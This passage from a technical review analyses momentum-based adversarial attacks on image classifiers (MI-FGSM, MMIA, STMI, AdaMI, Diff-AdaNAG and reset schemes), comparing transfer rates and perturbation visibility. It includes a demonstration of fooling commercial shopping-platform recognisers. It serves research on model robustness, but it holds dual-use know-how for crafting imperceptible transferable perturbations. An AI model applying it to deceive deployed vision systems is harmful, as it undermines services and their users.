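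*Making Adversarial Examples More Transferable and Indistinguishable* (2020) makes a similar criticism of the sign function and replaces it with tanh, which limits large gradients but leaves small ones almost unchanged. *Sampling-based Fast Gradient Rescaling Method for Highly Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2022) also replaces the sign function, but observes that it helps produce enough perturbation, which would make some of the movement at weak gradients useful.

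Ten iterations may also have been too few for MI-FGSM. With TI, DI and eight source models, it produced the chosen label on those models only 36.1 per cent of the time, compared with 73.8 per cent for Cut&Norm. An image that fails to produce the label on the source models is unlikely to do so on another model. Cut&Norm's advantage could therefore reflect faster progress in ten steps, and might shrink over the 300 iterations that the 2026 benchmark allows for targeted attacks. Zhang and colleagues say that their method also performs better in untargeted attacks, but the main paper's tables cover only targeted ones.

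A low average does not rule out large local changes. With an APD of 3.8, 24 per cent of the pixel values could change by the full 16 while the rest stay the same. Even in that extreme case, the root-mean-square change would be √(16 · 3.8), or 7.8. For MI-FGSM it must be at least 9.8, because the root-mean-square change cannot be smaller than the APD. Cut&Norm therefore makes the smaller change by either measure. Whether the change is less visible depends on where it falls, and the paper contains no SSIM or LPIPS scores and no test with human viewers.

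The nine models are also old. All are convolutional networks from 2017 or earlier, and none is a vision transformer. No independent replication appears to have been published by October 2026. The university's record of the paper by Zhang and colleagues shows no citations in Web of Science or Scopus, although these databases cover workshop papers incompletely.

Momentum's extra change may be more or less redundant on newer models. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) compared attacks on ten networks, including several transformers. Its main table appears to give the target models' accuracy under attack, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. Average accuracy was 92.60 per cent under PGD and 92.35 per cent under PGD with momentum. Adding momentum to one of the strongest combinations lowered accuracy only from 56.34 to 55.87 per cent.

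If momentum enlarged the perturbations in those tests, almost all of the enlargement was redundant for transfer. However, the table does not give the perturbations' sizes. The 2026 benchmark also found an 11-point gain from momentum on unseen models, and Wang and colleagues, who ran it, warn that some earlier studies may not have compared attacks fairly. The set-up clearly affects both how much momentum helps and what share of its perturbation an attacker could do without.

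### Leaving out half the image

Cut&Norm builds a different perturbation from the start, so it cannot show which part of an MI-FGSM perturbation is unnecessary. A more direct test is to keep the accumulated gradient but block some of the changes it would cause. The Mask Momentum Iterative Attack (MMIA), by Xinwei Zhang and colleagues, does this, choosing which changes to block by their location.

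At each iteration, MMIA adds the new gradient to the accumulated one, as MI-FGSM does. It then adds up the absolute values of the accumulated gradient over the three colour channels at each pixel, which gives one score per pixel. The mask M is 1 for the half of the pixels with the highest scores and 0 for the others, and the update is

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁) · M.

In each iteration, the selected pixels still take full sign steps, while the others keep their current values. The mask can change between iterations, so more than half of the pixels may have changed by the end.

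In the paper's opening figure, MMIA has an SSIM of 0.81, compared with 0.64 for MI-FGSM. The table gives the paper's combined score, success rate times SSIM, for ImageNet images built on ResNet-50.

| Model under attack | MI-FGSM | MMIA |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (the source model) | 63.6 | 71.7 |
| Inception v3 | 34.5 | 57.8 |
| VGG-16 | 38.6 | 56.5 |
| ShuffleNet, adversarially trained | 14.3 | 10.8 |

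A higher product could come from better transfer, a cleaner image or both, but we can infer from the scores that MMIA transferred better than MI-FGSM to Inception v3, even without the exact SSIM values. This assumes that each attack's images have the same SSIM whichever model receives them, so SSIM cancels when one of an attack's scores is divided by another. MI-FGSM's success rate on Inception v3 is then 54 per cent of its rate on ResNet-50, so it cannot exceed 54 per cent. MMIA's rate must be at least 57.8 per cent, since SSIM cannot exceed 1.

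This does not prove that the unselected half of the image was redundant, because MMIA also randomly transforms the image and averages gradients from several transformed copies. Both additions improve transfer in other attacks. Xinwei Zhang and colleagues ran a better test by varying the mask size from 10 to 100 per cent while keeping both additions in place. With Inception v3 as the source model, the success rate rose with mask size, so the pixels left out at 50 per cent were not strictly redundant.

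On the unseen models, the product of success and SSIM was highest with a mask of around 50 per cent. Larger masks raised success further but reduced SSIM by proportionally more. This optimum depends on the scoring rule, which gives equal weight to relative changes in success and SSIM. An attacker who cares mainly about success would choose a larger mask.

The mask also ignores how visible a change would be, because it selects pixels by the source model's sensitivity to them. Some may lie in a smooth sky, where changes are easier to see than in foliage. In a demonstration on the shopping platforms Taobao and PinDuoDuo, Xinwei Zhang and colleagues reduced the mask to 2 per cent and raised ε to 100. Both platforms misidentified the altered photograph of a banana. An attack can therefore succeed while changing few pixels at each step, but a change of 100 levels may be conspicuous.

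### Pulling back the largest changes

The stealthy transfer attack, ST, from *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, targets the pixel values that have moved furthest. It leaves the calculation of the accumulated gradient alone and adds a penalty to the attack's objective, which becomes

maximise J(x + δ, y) − λ‖δ‖∞, with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε.

The norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any pixel value, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. To apply it, the attack keeps a second list of numbers, v, which acts as a counterforce. At its default setting, each iteration updates the perturbation and then v:

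δₜ₊₁ = Π(δₜ + α · uₜ − α · vₜ)

vₜ₊₁ = Π₁(vₜ + β · (2δₜ₊₁ − δₜ)).

Here u is the direction from the original attack, Π keeps the image within the budget and the pixel range, and β controls how quickly v responds. Π₁ limits the sum of the absolute values in v to λ. When the sum exceeds λ, Π₁ moves every entry towards zero by the same amount, except that entries already closer to zero than that amount become zero. The counterforce therefore acts mainly on pixel values that have moved far from the original.

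The table compares the version for MI-FGSM, called STMI, with plain MI-FGSM and PGD at ε = 16. The success rate is an average over the source model, ResNet-50, and seven unseen models. The root-mean-square changes are approximate, calculated from the published signal-to-noise ratios.

| Attack | Average success | Root-mean-square change | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 31.98% | 9.5 | 0.155 |
| MI-FGSM | 42.86% | 11.5 | 0.289 |
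| STMI | 44.19% | 8.6 | 0.198 |

STMI reduced the root-mean-square change by about a quarter and LPIPS by almost a third, while success rose slightly. This is stronger evidence of redundancy in MI-FGSM than the Cut&Norm result, because STMI still uses momentum. But part of the improvement may come from proportional steps, since the printed update contains no sign function. The researchers also chose λ separately for each attack, which could explain the small gain in success.

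The largest change to any pixel value usually remained at ε, even though the penalty applies directly to it. The researchers suggest that ST instead reduces the number of pixel values at this limit. Based on the noise calculation, momentum should put more than a third of the image's pixel values there. Cut&Norm and MMIA, by contrast, reduce the perturbation mostly where the gradient is weak.

The extra perturbation is redundant only up to a point. Raising λ from a low value improved the image measures while success stayed about the same or rose slightly, but a stronger penalty made both success and the size of the perturbation collapse. Lowering ε for plain MI-FGSM gave a worse combination of success and image quality than raising λ, so the penalty does more than shrink the whole perturbation. STMI made a smaller root-mean-square change than PGD, but PGD had the better LPIPS score. The researchers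 did not ask people to compare the images.

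## Damping the accumulated gradient

The simplest way to damp the accumulated gradient is to lower the decay factor μ. This has a large effect on pixel value A from the earlier example, whose gradients almost cancel. With μ = 0.9, the sums are 3, 0.7, 2.6, 0.4, 2.3, 0.1, 2.1, −0.1, 1.9 and −0.3, so the attack steps down twice and the value ends at +9.6 instead of +16. With μ = 0.5, the second sum is already negative, the steps alternate, and the value ends where it began.

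At pixel value B, where the gradient turns negative after the first iteration, damping makes the steps reverse sooner. MI-FGSM takes four upward steps with μ = 1, three with μ = 0.9 and two with μ = 0.5.

| μ | Final change at A | Final change at B | Mean absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −12.8 | 6.4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −9.6 | 4.8 |
| 0.9 | +9.6 | −6.4 | 8.0 |
| 1 | +16 | −3.2 | 9.6 |

At μ = 0.5 the mean change is smaller than without momentum, because A no longer drifts while B still reverses one iteration late. This result depends on how common each pattern is, so most images will not behave this way.

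The noise calculation gives a more general picture. If the gradients are independent and normally distributed, the accumulated gradients at iterations i and j (with i before j) have the correlation

ρ = μʲ⁻ⁱ · √((1 − μ²ⁱ)/(1 − μ²ʲ)),

or √(i/j) when μ = 1. The product of their signs then averages (2/π) · arcsin ρ. Adding these averages over all pairs of steps, as before, gives the mean squared net number of steps. The last two columns convert it to a root-mean-square change in pixel values at ε = 16, with α = ε/T.

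| μ | Mean squared net steps, T = 10 | Change, T = 10 | Change, T = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5.1 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 7.2 | 2.4 |
| 0.9 | 46 | 10.8 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 55 | 11.9 | 11.4 |
| 2 | 90 | 15.2 | 15.9 |

With ten iterations, μ = 0.9 removes only about a tenth of what momentum added, while μ = 0.5 removes two thirds. Damping has much more effect in long attacks. With μ = 0.9, a gradient loses two thirds of its weight after ten iterations, so a run of 100 iterations contains many nearly independent stretches that partly cancel one another.

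### What a smaller μ costs

Dong and colleagues varied μ and found that transfer peaked near μ = 1 on all three unseen models they tested. They did not measure the size or visibility of the perturbations, but the noise calculation suggests that the perturbation grows with μ. Between 0 and 1, transfer also rises, so lowering μ would give up some success for a smaller perturbation. Above 1, transfer declines while the perturbation would keep growing, so an attacker has no reason to use those values.

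The best compromise is probably a μ somewhat below 1. If the success curve is smooth, it is nearly flat around its peak, so lowering μ slightly barely reduces transfer but already shrinks the perturbation. How far an attacker could lower μ before the loss of transfer became serious depends on the shape of the curve for the particular models.

Damping barely lowers the success rate for an attacker who only wants to fool the source model, since I-FGSM and MI-FGSM both succeeded on at least 98.5 per cent of the images with each of the four ordinarily trained source models.

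### Shrinking the steps instead

An attack can also keep its full memory and take smaller steps as it proceeds. Unlike damping, which weakens the influence of early gradients, this can strengthen it. Suppose the ten steps shrink in proportion to 1/√t, from 3.2 to 1.0, so that they still add up to 16. With μ = 1, pixel value A still reaches +16, because its steps never change direction. Pixel value B ends at +1.7 instead of −3.2, because its four upward steps come while the steps are long, and the six downward ones are too short to undo them.

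Shrinking the steps also does not by itself make the perturbation smaller. If the steps have random directions and a fixed total length, uneven steps cancel less completely than even ones. For I-FGSM, the schedule just described raises the root-mean-square change from 5.1 to 5.5. The change falls only if the later steps shrink without the earlier ones growing, which leaves more of the attack's budget unused. For example, if the first step stays at 1.6, no pixel value can move by more than 8.

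Li, He and colleagues (2025), in *AdvAD*, describe an attack whose steps fade in two ways. It borrows its equations from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, but it needs no network other than the model under attack. The final image is

x′ = x + Σ λₜ · δₜ,

where t counts down from T to 1. The coefficients λₜ come from the noise schedule and become smaller as the attack proceeds. Each δₜ is a clipped multiple of the gradient of log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the true class. The clipping limit for δₜ is set so that all the terms together cannot exceed the budget.

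The second source of fading is the gradient itself. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss tends to grow as p falls, but that of log(1 − p) shrinks towards zero. With log(1 − p), the attack therefore almost stops changing the image once the model is confidently wrong. This resembles the early stopping in PGD-Imp, but is gradual. A sign step would cancel this slowdown because it ignores the gradient's magnitude.

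On four networks, AdvAD fooled the attacked model 99.9 per cent of the time, with an average L2 norm of 1.34 (for pixel values between 0 and 1) and an SSIM of 0.9971. Li and colleagues report that the success rate is 17.3 percentage points higher and the L2 norm 0.97 lower than for earlier imperceptible attacks. The reported signal-to-noise ratio corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 0.8 of a brightness level.

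AdvAD has no accumulated gradient, so damping cannot explain its result. The shrinking coefficients, the fading gradient and the absence of the sign function all help to keep the change small, but the headline figures do not show how much each contributes. Those figures also measure success only on the model that supplied the gradients. AdvAD's images would probably transfer poorly to other models, for the same reason as those from PGD-Imp.

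### Why sign steps may fail to converge

Three further methods change both the momentum and the step size. Their inventors wanted attacks that provably converge, meaning that the loss approaches the highest value possible within the budget. *On the Convergence of an Adaptive Momentum Method for Adversarial Attacks*, by Long, Tao and colleagues, cites a 2019 result by Karimireddy and colleagues that sign-based methods fail to reach the optimum even in several convex problems, which have no poor local optima to get stuck in.

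This can happen, for example, when the gradients of two pixel values a and b alternate between (−1.5, +0.5) and (+0.5, −1.5). Both gradients average −0.5, so the attack should lower both values. Sign steps instead move the pair by (−α, +α) and then by (+α, −α), returning it to the start. The loss −|a − b| − ½|a + b| produces these gradients when a + b is positive and the steps keep crossing the line a = b. Shorter steps do not help, because a + b still never changes.

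Momentum fixes the problem in this example. After two iterations the accumulated gradient is (−1, −1), and the sign step lowers both values. But MI-FGSM still moves every pixel value by the full α at every iteration, so it cannot settle at a maximum.

However, convergence theory gives no general reason to damp momentum. Long and colleagues describe two families of proofs for momentum methods, one requiring the momentum parameter to fall towards 0 over time and the other requiring it to rise towards 1, for instance as t/(t + 2). Most practical attacks keep it constant.

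It is also unclear how much convergence matters here. A ten-iteration attack has little time to converge, and maximising the loss on the source model does not necessarily improve transfer. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that transfer depends on factors beyond optimisation, such as the loss function and the characteristics of the perturbation.

### AdaMI

AdaMI, by Tao and colleagues, stays closest to MI-FGSM. If hₜ is the gradient at iteration t, the update is

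gₜ₊₁ = μₜ · gₜ + hₜ / ‖hₜ‖₁

vₜ₊₁ = β · vₜ + (1 − β) · gₜ₊₁²

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + αₜ · gₜ₊₁ / √vₜ₊₁).

The first line is the accumulated gradient. The second keeps a running average of its square, separately for each pixel value, and the third divides the accumulated gradient by the square root of that average. With β = 0, the average contains only the current square, so the ratio becomes the sign and the method is MI-FGSM. With a larger β, a pixel value moves further than αₜ when its accumulated gradient is larger in magnitude than the root of the average, and less far when it is smaller.

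AdaMI compares a pixel value's gradient only with that value's own gradients, whereas Cut&Norm compares each gradient with the average over the whole image. Under AdaMI, a value whose accumulated gradient is always tiny therefore moves about as far as one whose accumulated gradient is always large. This is also the feature of the sign step that seems to waste the most perturbation.

In practice, AdaMI barely damps the accumulated gradient. Its decay factor falls over time as μₜ = μ · λᵗ⁻¹, but because λ is 0.999, μₜ is less than 1 per cent below its starting value after ten iterations and would take almost 700 iterations to halve.

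The decay matters only for the proof. Tao and colleagues show that the gap between the best possible loss and the loss at the average of all the images visited shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T. They assume that the gradients are bounded, that the step size falls as α/√t, and that the loss is concave (shaped like a single dome), which they argue is reasonable because the budget is small. But a concave loss has no poor local maxima, so if this assumption held, momentum could not help transfer by escaping them, which was the original explanation.

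The guarantee also has little bearing on an attack of ordinary length. In the bound for the simpler version without scaling, the term due to the decaying momentum is

μ · D² / (2α · (1 − λ)² · T),

where D limits the distance between two images within the budget. With λ = 0.999, (1 − λ)² is one millionth. If μ = 1, this term would need about a trillion iterations to become as small as D²/(2α√T), a term that is present even without momentum. The true behaviour may be far better than the bound, but the proof cannot establish that after ten iterations.

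Tao and colleagues tested AdaMI in the experiments described earlier, with ε = 8 and ResNet-34 as the source model. The table gives each attack's average success rate on seven unseen models, calculated from the published rates. AdaGrad scales its steps similarly, without momentum. AdaMI-G uses momentum but scales its steps by the squares of the raw gradients. AutoAttack is a standard combination of attacks for testing a model with access to its internals.

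| Attack | Success on unseen models | FID |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 12.8% | 10.1 |
| PGD | 13.0% | 13.0 |
| I-FGSM | 13.9% | 11.7 |
| AdaGrad | 14.8% | 13.5 |
| MI-FGSM | 27.0% | 30.3 |
| AdaMI-G | 27.0% | 37.3 |
| AdaMI | 28.9% | 34.6 |

AdaMI's transfer rate is about 2 percentage points higher than MI-FGSM's, but its FID is worse. The claim that its perturbations are less perceptible holds only against AdaMI-G. The decay factor is practically constant, so the new scaling must account for both differences from MI-FGSM. One likely reason for the higher FID is that AdaMI no longer caps each step at αₜ. The running average v starts from zero, so the first step is 1/√(1 − β) times as long as a sign step, or about three times as long if β = 0.9.

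The effect on FID is similar in other attacks. Tao and colleagues added the scaling to seven momentum attacks, including MI-FGSM, and FID rose in all of them except PGN, where it fell from 56.4 to 56.2. The gain in transfer depends on the source model. When they built the images on Inception v3, AdaMI's average over seven unseen models was almost 4 points higher than MI-FGSM's, but on the vision transformer Swin-T the difference was less than half a point.

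A better test of momentum in the same table compares AdaGrad with AdaMI-G, since neither takes the sign of the gradient and only AdaMI-G uses momentum. Transfer rises by 12 points and FID nearly triples from AdaGrad to AdaMI-G, much as they do from I-FGSM to MI-FGSM. The two methods also average the squared gradients differently, so momentum may not account for the whole change. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that momentum makes the perturbation more visible only because of the sign step, at least when the update to each pixel value is scaled by its past gradients.

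The paper's ablation varies β and the kind of scaling but not μ, so it cannot show whether real damping would have lowered FID.

### AdaMSI-FGM

In the 2024 method of Long and colleagues, the momentum parameter changes from one iteration to the next. AdaMSI-FGM does not store a sum of gradients. It remembers the image's last movement and repeats part of it:

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · hₜ / √vₜ + βₜ · (xₜ − xₜ₋₁)).

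Here vₜ is the average of the squared gradients so far at each pixel value (leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero), and βₜ plays the part of the decay factor. It depends on the size of the last two gradients:

βₜ = sₜ₋₁ / (sₜ + 1), with sₜ = λ^(t/2) · ‖hₜ‖₁.

With λ = 0.6, the value used in the tests, this rule can either damp or amplify earlier movement. If the gradient's L1 norm stays at 1, βₜ falls from 0.48 at the second iteration to 0.09 at the tenth, so earlier movement soon has little effect. If the norm stays at 100, βₜ is 1.27 at the second iteration and still 1.14 at the tenth, so each movement carries over at more than its full size until clipping stops it. A sudden rise in the gradient norm also lowers βₜ, because the new norm is in the denominator.

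Long and colleagues prove that the regret, the total amount by which the loss falls short of its best possible value over T iterations, grows no faster than √T. The average shortfall per iteration therefore shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T. The proof requires a concave loss, bounded gradients and a step size that falls with time, but the experiments used a constant step of 0.1 of a brightness level, which the theorem does not cover. They also point out that setting λ to 0, which removes momentum altogether, leaves the worst-case growth rate unchanged, so the guarantee does not depend on momentum.

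In the first AdaMSI-FGM experiment, with ε = 4, ten iterations and 500 images, the attack transferred better than PGD and AutoAttack. From ResNet-34 to VGG-11, for example, it succeeded 62.4 per cent of the time, against 46.6 per cent for PGD and 48.4 per cent for AutoAttack. This comparison doesn't show whether the improvement comes from changing the momentum or from using momentum at all, because neither of the other attacks carries movement from one step to the next in the same way, and PGD has no momentum.

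The comparison with MI-FGSM is more informative, and its results are mixed. On adversarially trained targets, AdaMSI-FGM did better in all twelve pairs of models, by 0.4 to 5.4 percentage points. On ordinarily trained targets, it did better in six pairs, worse in five and equally well in one, and it was slightly weaker on all four source models. The paper gives ε = 4 for all its tests, but its 44.5 per cent for MI-FGSM from Inception v3 to Inception v4 matches other groups' results at ε = 16, so this experiment probably used the larger budget.

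Long and colleagues illustrate visibility with nine example images and judge the noise in all of them imperceptible. Lin and Long (2025), in *The strength of Nesterov’s accelerated gradient in boosting transferability*, measured visibility at ε = 4 with 20 iterations. Averaged over twelve source models, FID was 14.0 for PGD, 26.1 for AdaMSI-FGM and 30.6 for NI-FGSM, the Nesterov variant of MI-FGSM. AdaMSI-FGM had a lower FID than NI-FGSM with every source model, but it usually transferred less well. With ResNet-18 as the source, for example, NI-FGSM transferred better to all eleven unseen models, and LPIPS was 0.06 for both attacks.

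That result also conflicts with the earlier paper, in which Long and colleagues say that AdaMSI-FGM transfers better than NI-FGSM between ordinary models. The later tests doubled both the number of iterations and the basic step size of AdaMSI-FGM, and either change could have changed the ranking. The main text of the earlier paper has no ablation that varies the momentum rule while holding the scaling fixed, so it is unclear whether the adaptive βₜ contributes anything.

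### Diff-AdaNAG

Lin and Long combine scaled steps, a fuller version of Nesterov's method and a diffusion model. Diff-AdaNAG keeps two versions of the altered image, x and z, and updates them as follows:

ωₜ = (1 − θₜ) · xₜ + θₜ · zₜ

vₜ = vₜ₋₁ + hₜ²

zₜ₊₁ = Π(zₜ + (ηₜ/θₜ) · hₜ / vₜ)

xₜ₊₁ = (1 − θₜ) · xₜ + θₜ · zₜ₊₁.

The attack adds noise to ωₜ and uses the diffusion model to remove that noise before computing the gradient hₜ. The gradient therefore comes from a cleaned image that is closer to a natural photograph. The cleaning affects only the gradient, because the attack applies the resulting step to z. The attack returns the image x. The weight θₜ starts at 1 and then falls.

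The method has no decay factor. Past gradients remain in the position of z, and x is a running weighted average of the positions that z has visited. This averaging damps back-and-forth movement. If z swings between +4 and −4 at some pixel value, x settles in between.

The early steps are large. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the printed formula makes the first step at each pixel value 0.025 divided by the size of its gradient. This exceeds the budget of 4/255 unless the size of the gradient is above 1.6, so the first iteration takes nearly every pixel value to the limit, as FGSM would. The final change can be smaller only because z later reverses direction and x averages over z's path.

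Lin and Long leave a convergence proof for such attacks to future work and appeal to known results for Nesterov's method on smooth convex problems. The table shows their results for 500 images with ResNet-18 as the source model, ε = 4 and 20 iterations. The success rates are averages over eleven unseen models, calculated from the published figures. Diff-PGD is PGD with a similar cleaning step.

| Attack | Success on unseen models | FID | LPIPS |
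|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 42.2% | 16.1 | 0.03 |
| AdaMSI-FGM | 52.7% | 28.4 | 0.06 |
| Diff-PGD | 55.3% | 33.3 | 0.05 |
| NI-FGSM | 57.8% | 36.0 | 0.06 |
| Diff-AdaNAG | 62.3% | 23.7 | 0.03 |

Diff-AdaNAG beat NI-FGSM on transfer and on both image measures, so in this setting a momentum attack can succeed without the larger perturbation score. Plain PGD was still less visible than Diff-AdaNAG by FID with all twelve source models, and by LPIPS it was better with seven and tied with four. Lin and Long suggest that PGD scores well because it is a weaker attack, which fits the earlier evidence that FID responds to changes that mislead networks.

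SqueezeNet was the exception on LPIPS, with scores of 0.07 for Diff-AdaNAG and 0.12 for PGD. All five attacks scored far worse on LPIPS with this source model than with any other. One version of LPIPS is built on SqueezeNet, and if Lin and Long used it, the attacks may have distorted the LPIPS scores as well as the classifier's output.

The diffusion step does not seem to explain the low FID. From PGD to Diff-PGD, FID doubled and LPIPS rose from 0.03 to 0.05, although the cleaning was meant to make the attack stealthier. The improvement from Diff-PGD to Diff-AdaNAG must then come mainly from the new update rule, which includes the scaling, the look-ahead and the averaging of positions, unless the two methods apply the diffusion model differently in some way that matters. Lin and Long did not test AdaNAG without the diffusion model, or remove only the averaging.

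They also compared Diff-AdaNAG with four attacks that disturb a network's internal features. The strongest of these was CAAM, which shuffles and reweights channels. The paper's text gives Diff-AdaNAG the highest average transfer rate, at 45.0 per cent against 42.8 for CAAM, but the rates in its table average 49.7 per cent for Diff-AdaNAG and 51.1 for CAAM. Although the transfer rates are close either way, Diff-AdaNAG had a far better average FID, at 21.7 against 40.7 for CAAM.

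The ablations cover the diffusion model and the step size η. More sampling steps or more cleaning reduced transfer and slightly improved imperceptibility. A run with θₜ fixed at 1 would show what the averaging contributes, because x, z and ω would then coincide and the attack would take scaled steps from the current gradient with no momentum.

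## Resetting the accumulated gradient

A reset discards all the old gradients at once, whereas damping weakens them a little at every iteration. The attack sets the accumulated gradient g to zero at the start of an iteration and continues from the current image. The sum for that iteration contains only the new gradient, as if μ were 0, so the step is an ordinary I-FGSM step.

An attack can also reset the accumulated gradient for individual pixel values by zeroing their entries in g and keeping the rest. Either way, a reset does not undo earlier changes to the image. A pixel value that has risen by 8 keeps that increase until later steps change it.

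### Resets and restarts

The literature uses "restart" for several procedures that treat the image and the accumulated gradient differently.

| Procedure | Image | Accumulated gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Reset | stays where it is | becomes zero |
| Random restart | moves to a new random point within the budget | starts again from zero |
| Return to the best image | moves back to the image with the highest loss so far | need not change |
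| Momentum initialisation | moves back to the clean image | stays |

Random restarts repeat the whole attack. In *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022), the first run starts at the centre of the allowed range and the others start at uniformly random points. Each run adds the computation of a full attack, so Chiang, Geiping and colleagues looked for a less computationally expensive alternative in *WITCHcraft* (2019). *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) reports that random restarts bring only marginal gains.

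Auto-PGD, from *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), starts with a step size of 2ε and decides at fixed checkpoints whether to halve it. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), it typically halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the iterations since the last checkpoint raised the loss. It then continues from the image with the highest loss so far, which can undo recent changes to the pixels.

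### When to reset

An attack could reset the accumulated gradient at a fixed interval, or once the source model is fooled, which is when an early-stopping attack would end. It could also reset when the new gradient opposes the accumulated one, either over the whole image or at a single pixel value.

The table shows the effect of such rules on the two pixel values from the earlier example, with μ = 1 and steps of 1.6. The gradient at A is +3 at first and then alternates between −2 and +2, while the gradient at B is +3.5 at first and then −1 nine times.

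| When the attack resets | Final change at A | Final change at B | Mean absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never (MI-FGSM) | +16 | −3.2 | 9.6 |
| Every two iterations | +9.6 | −9.6 | 9.6 |
| Every five iterations | +3.2 | −3.2 | 3.2 |
| Once, if the source model is fooled after three | −1.6 | −6.4 | 4.0 |
| At each pixel value, when the new gradient opposes the sum | 0 | −12.8 | 6.4 |
| At each pixel value, on the second opposing gradient in a row | +16 | −9.6 | 12.8 |

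The second, third and fourth results for A are fragile. After a reset, A's equal and opposite gradients sum to exactly zero at every other iteration, so the value does not change there. Real gradients would rarely cancel exactly, so small differences between them would determine those steps.

Resetting the sum separately for each pixel value, whenever the new gradient disagrees with it in sign, makes the attack take exactly the same steps as I-FGSM, except where a gradient is exactly zero. If the new gradient agrees with the sum, adding it leaves the sign unchanged. If it disagrees, the reset leaves only the new gradient. The sum therefore always has the sign of the current gradient. This removes the drift at A and restores the prompt reversal at B, but it also removes all the averaging that helps MI-FGSM transfer.

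A reset rule applied to each pixel value separately differs from I-FGSM only if it allows some disagreement between the new gradient and the accumulated one. Resetting after two opposing gradients in a row makes B reverse sooner, but A never meets this condition and drifts to the limit. The mean change is then larger than with no reset.

GRA, an attack in the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, takes a milder approach by penalising changes in a gradient's sign between neighbouring iterations. It fooled the unseen models 65.4 per cent of the time on average, about twice the rate of MI-FGSM. However, GRA also averages gradients from nearby images, so the benchmark does not show how much the penalty contributes.

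A whole-image test for disagreement checks whether the sum of ĝᵢgᵢ over all pixel values is negative, where ĝ is the new normalised gradient. In the two-value example the sum is negative at every iteration, which again gives I-FGSM. In a real attack the outcome is hard to predict, because gradients from different iterations have a cosine similarity close to zero. With 150,528 independent entries, the similarity would vary by chance by only about 0.003 either way, so a true similarity of +0.01 would almost never trigger a reset and one of −0.01 almost always would.

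Fixed intervals are easier to analyse. If the gradients are pure noise, the stretches between resets are independent, and resetting every k iterations, where k divides T, gives a mean squared net number of steps of T(k + 1)/2. The table gives the corresponding root-mean-square change in pixel values at ε = 16 and T = 10.

| Interval k | Mean squared net steps | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (I-FGSM) | 10 | 5.1 |
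| 2 | 15 | 6.2 |
| 5 | 30 | 8.8 |
| 10 (no reset) | 55 | 11.9 |

A single reset halfway through would thus remove almost half of what momentum adds. It would also limit the averaging to five gradients, which lowers the share of correct signs from 74 to 67 per cent in the earlier example of a weak gradient hidden in noise. Each reset takes that share back to 58 per cent, the figure for a single gradient.

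A late reset may do more harm than this suggests, because it discards the gradients computed near the clean image. Zhang, Yao and Wang (2024) argue in *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability* that these gradients matter most for transfer. When they made the early steps longer and the later ones shorter, the average success rate of MI-FGSM rose from 55.6 per cent to between 56.4 and 59.9 per cent, depending on the schedule. Their argument is a reason not to reset once the source model is fooled, because the attack would then use only gradients from images that are already misclassified.

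### Why a reset can stop overshooting

The best-developed case for resetting comes from convex optimisation. *Adaptive Restart for Accelerated Gradient Schemes* (O'Donoghue and Candès, 2012) studies Nesterov's method, which adds a multiple β of the last movement to each step. The paper's "restart" keeps the current position and sets the momentum to zero, which is what this section calls a reset.

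On a quadratic function, the best value of β depends on the condition number κ, the ratio of the steepest curvature to the shallowest:

β* = (1 − 1/√κ) / (1 + 1/√κ).

For κ = 100, β* is 0.82. The method approaches the optimum slowly from one side if β is smaller than β*, and repeatedly overshoots it if β is larger, so that the loss oscillates with a period proportional to √κ. When κ is unknown, the usual version of the method lets β rise towards 1, and β eventually exceeds β*. A reset at the right moment stops the overshoot before it wastes many iterations.

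O'Donoghue and Candès propose two signals for that moment. Translated from minimising a loss to maximising one, they are

J(xₜ) < J(xₜ₋₁), or ∇J · (xₜ − xₜ₋₁) < 0.

The function rule, on the left, resets when the loss has fallen. The gradient rule, on the right, resets when the last movement points against the gradient at the look-ahead point from which the method made that movement. The two performed about equally well. The gradient rule uses only quantities the method has already computed, and it may be numerically more stable near the optimum. On a quadratic, either rule resets about every 3.07√κ iterations and achieves the best possible order of convergence without requiring the value of κ.

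For several years, adaptive restart was a heuristic with only a partial analysis. *Adaptive Restart of the Optimized Gradient Method for Convex Optimization* (2017) notes that there was still no general convergence proof. *Accelerated Gradient Methods with Gradient Restart* (2024) proves convergence for the gradient rule, but only for strongly convex functions, which curve by at least a fixed positive amount everywhere.

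The method can be used when individual variables are limited to a range. One of the examples by O'Donoghue and Candès has 500 variables, each kept between −1 and 1, a constraint similar to a perturbation budget. However, three of the method's other assumptions do not hold for MI-FGSM.

The theory requires steps that shrink as the gradient shrinks, but sign steps keep their length after a reset. In the earlier example, where the loss peaks when a pixel value changes by +1, MI-FGSM makes the change swing between −1.6 and 3.2. The function rule narrows this range to between 0 and 3.2, but the value still cannot settle at the peak.

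The loss of a neural network is also not convex (or concave, for an attacker who maximises it). O'Donoghue and Candès rely on the function being nearly quadratic close to the optimum. They describe the effect of resets elsewhere as unclear, and sometimes saw resets far from the optimum slow early progress slightly. Ten sign steps may never reach the nearly quadratic region. Even on a quadratic, ten iterations would be enough for a reset only if κ were below about 11.

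Finally, the theory measures success by the loss being optimised, and a higher loss on the source model does not necessarily improve transfer. The convergence proofs for damped attacks have the same limitation.

### The warm restart attack

Li (2021), in *Adversarial examples attack based on random warm restart mechanism*, describes an attack that does reset its momentum. RWR-NM-PGD runs in cycles, each longer than the last. A new cycle sets the accumulated gradient to zero, adds fresh random noise and returns the step size to its maximum, but it continues from the image that the previous cycle produced. After j of the n iterations in a cycle, the step size is

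α = α_min + ½ · (α_max − α_min) · (1 + cos(πj/n)).

The idea comes from network training, where such schedules are called warm restarts. Within a cycle, the update is

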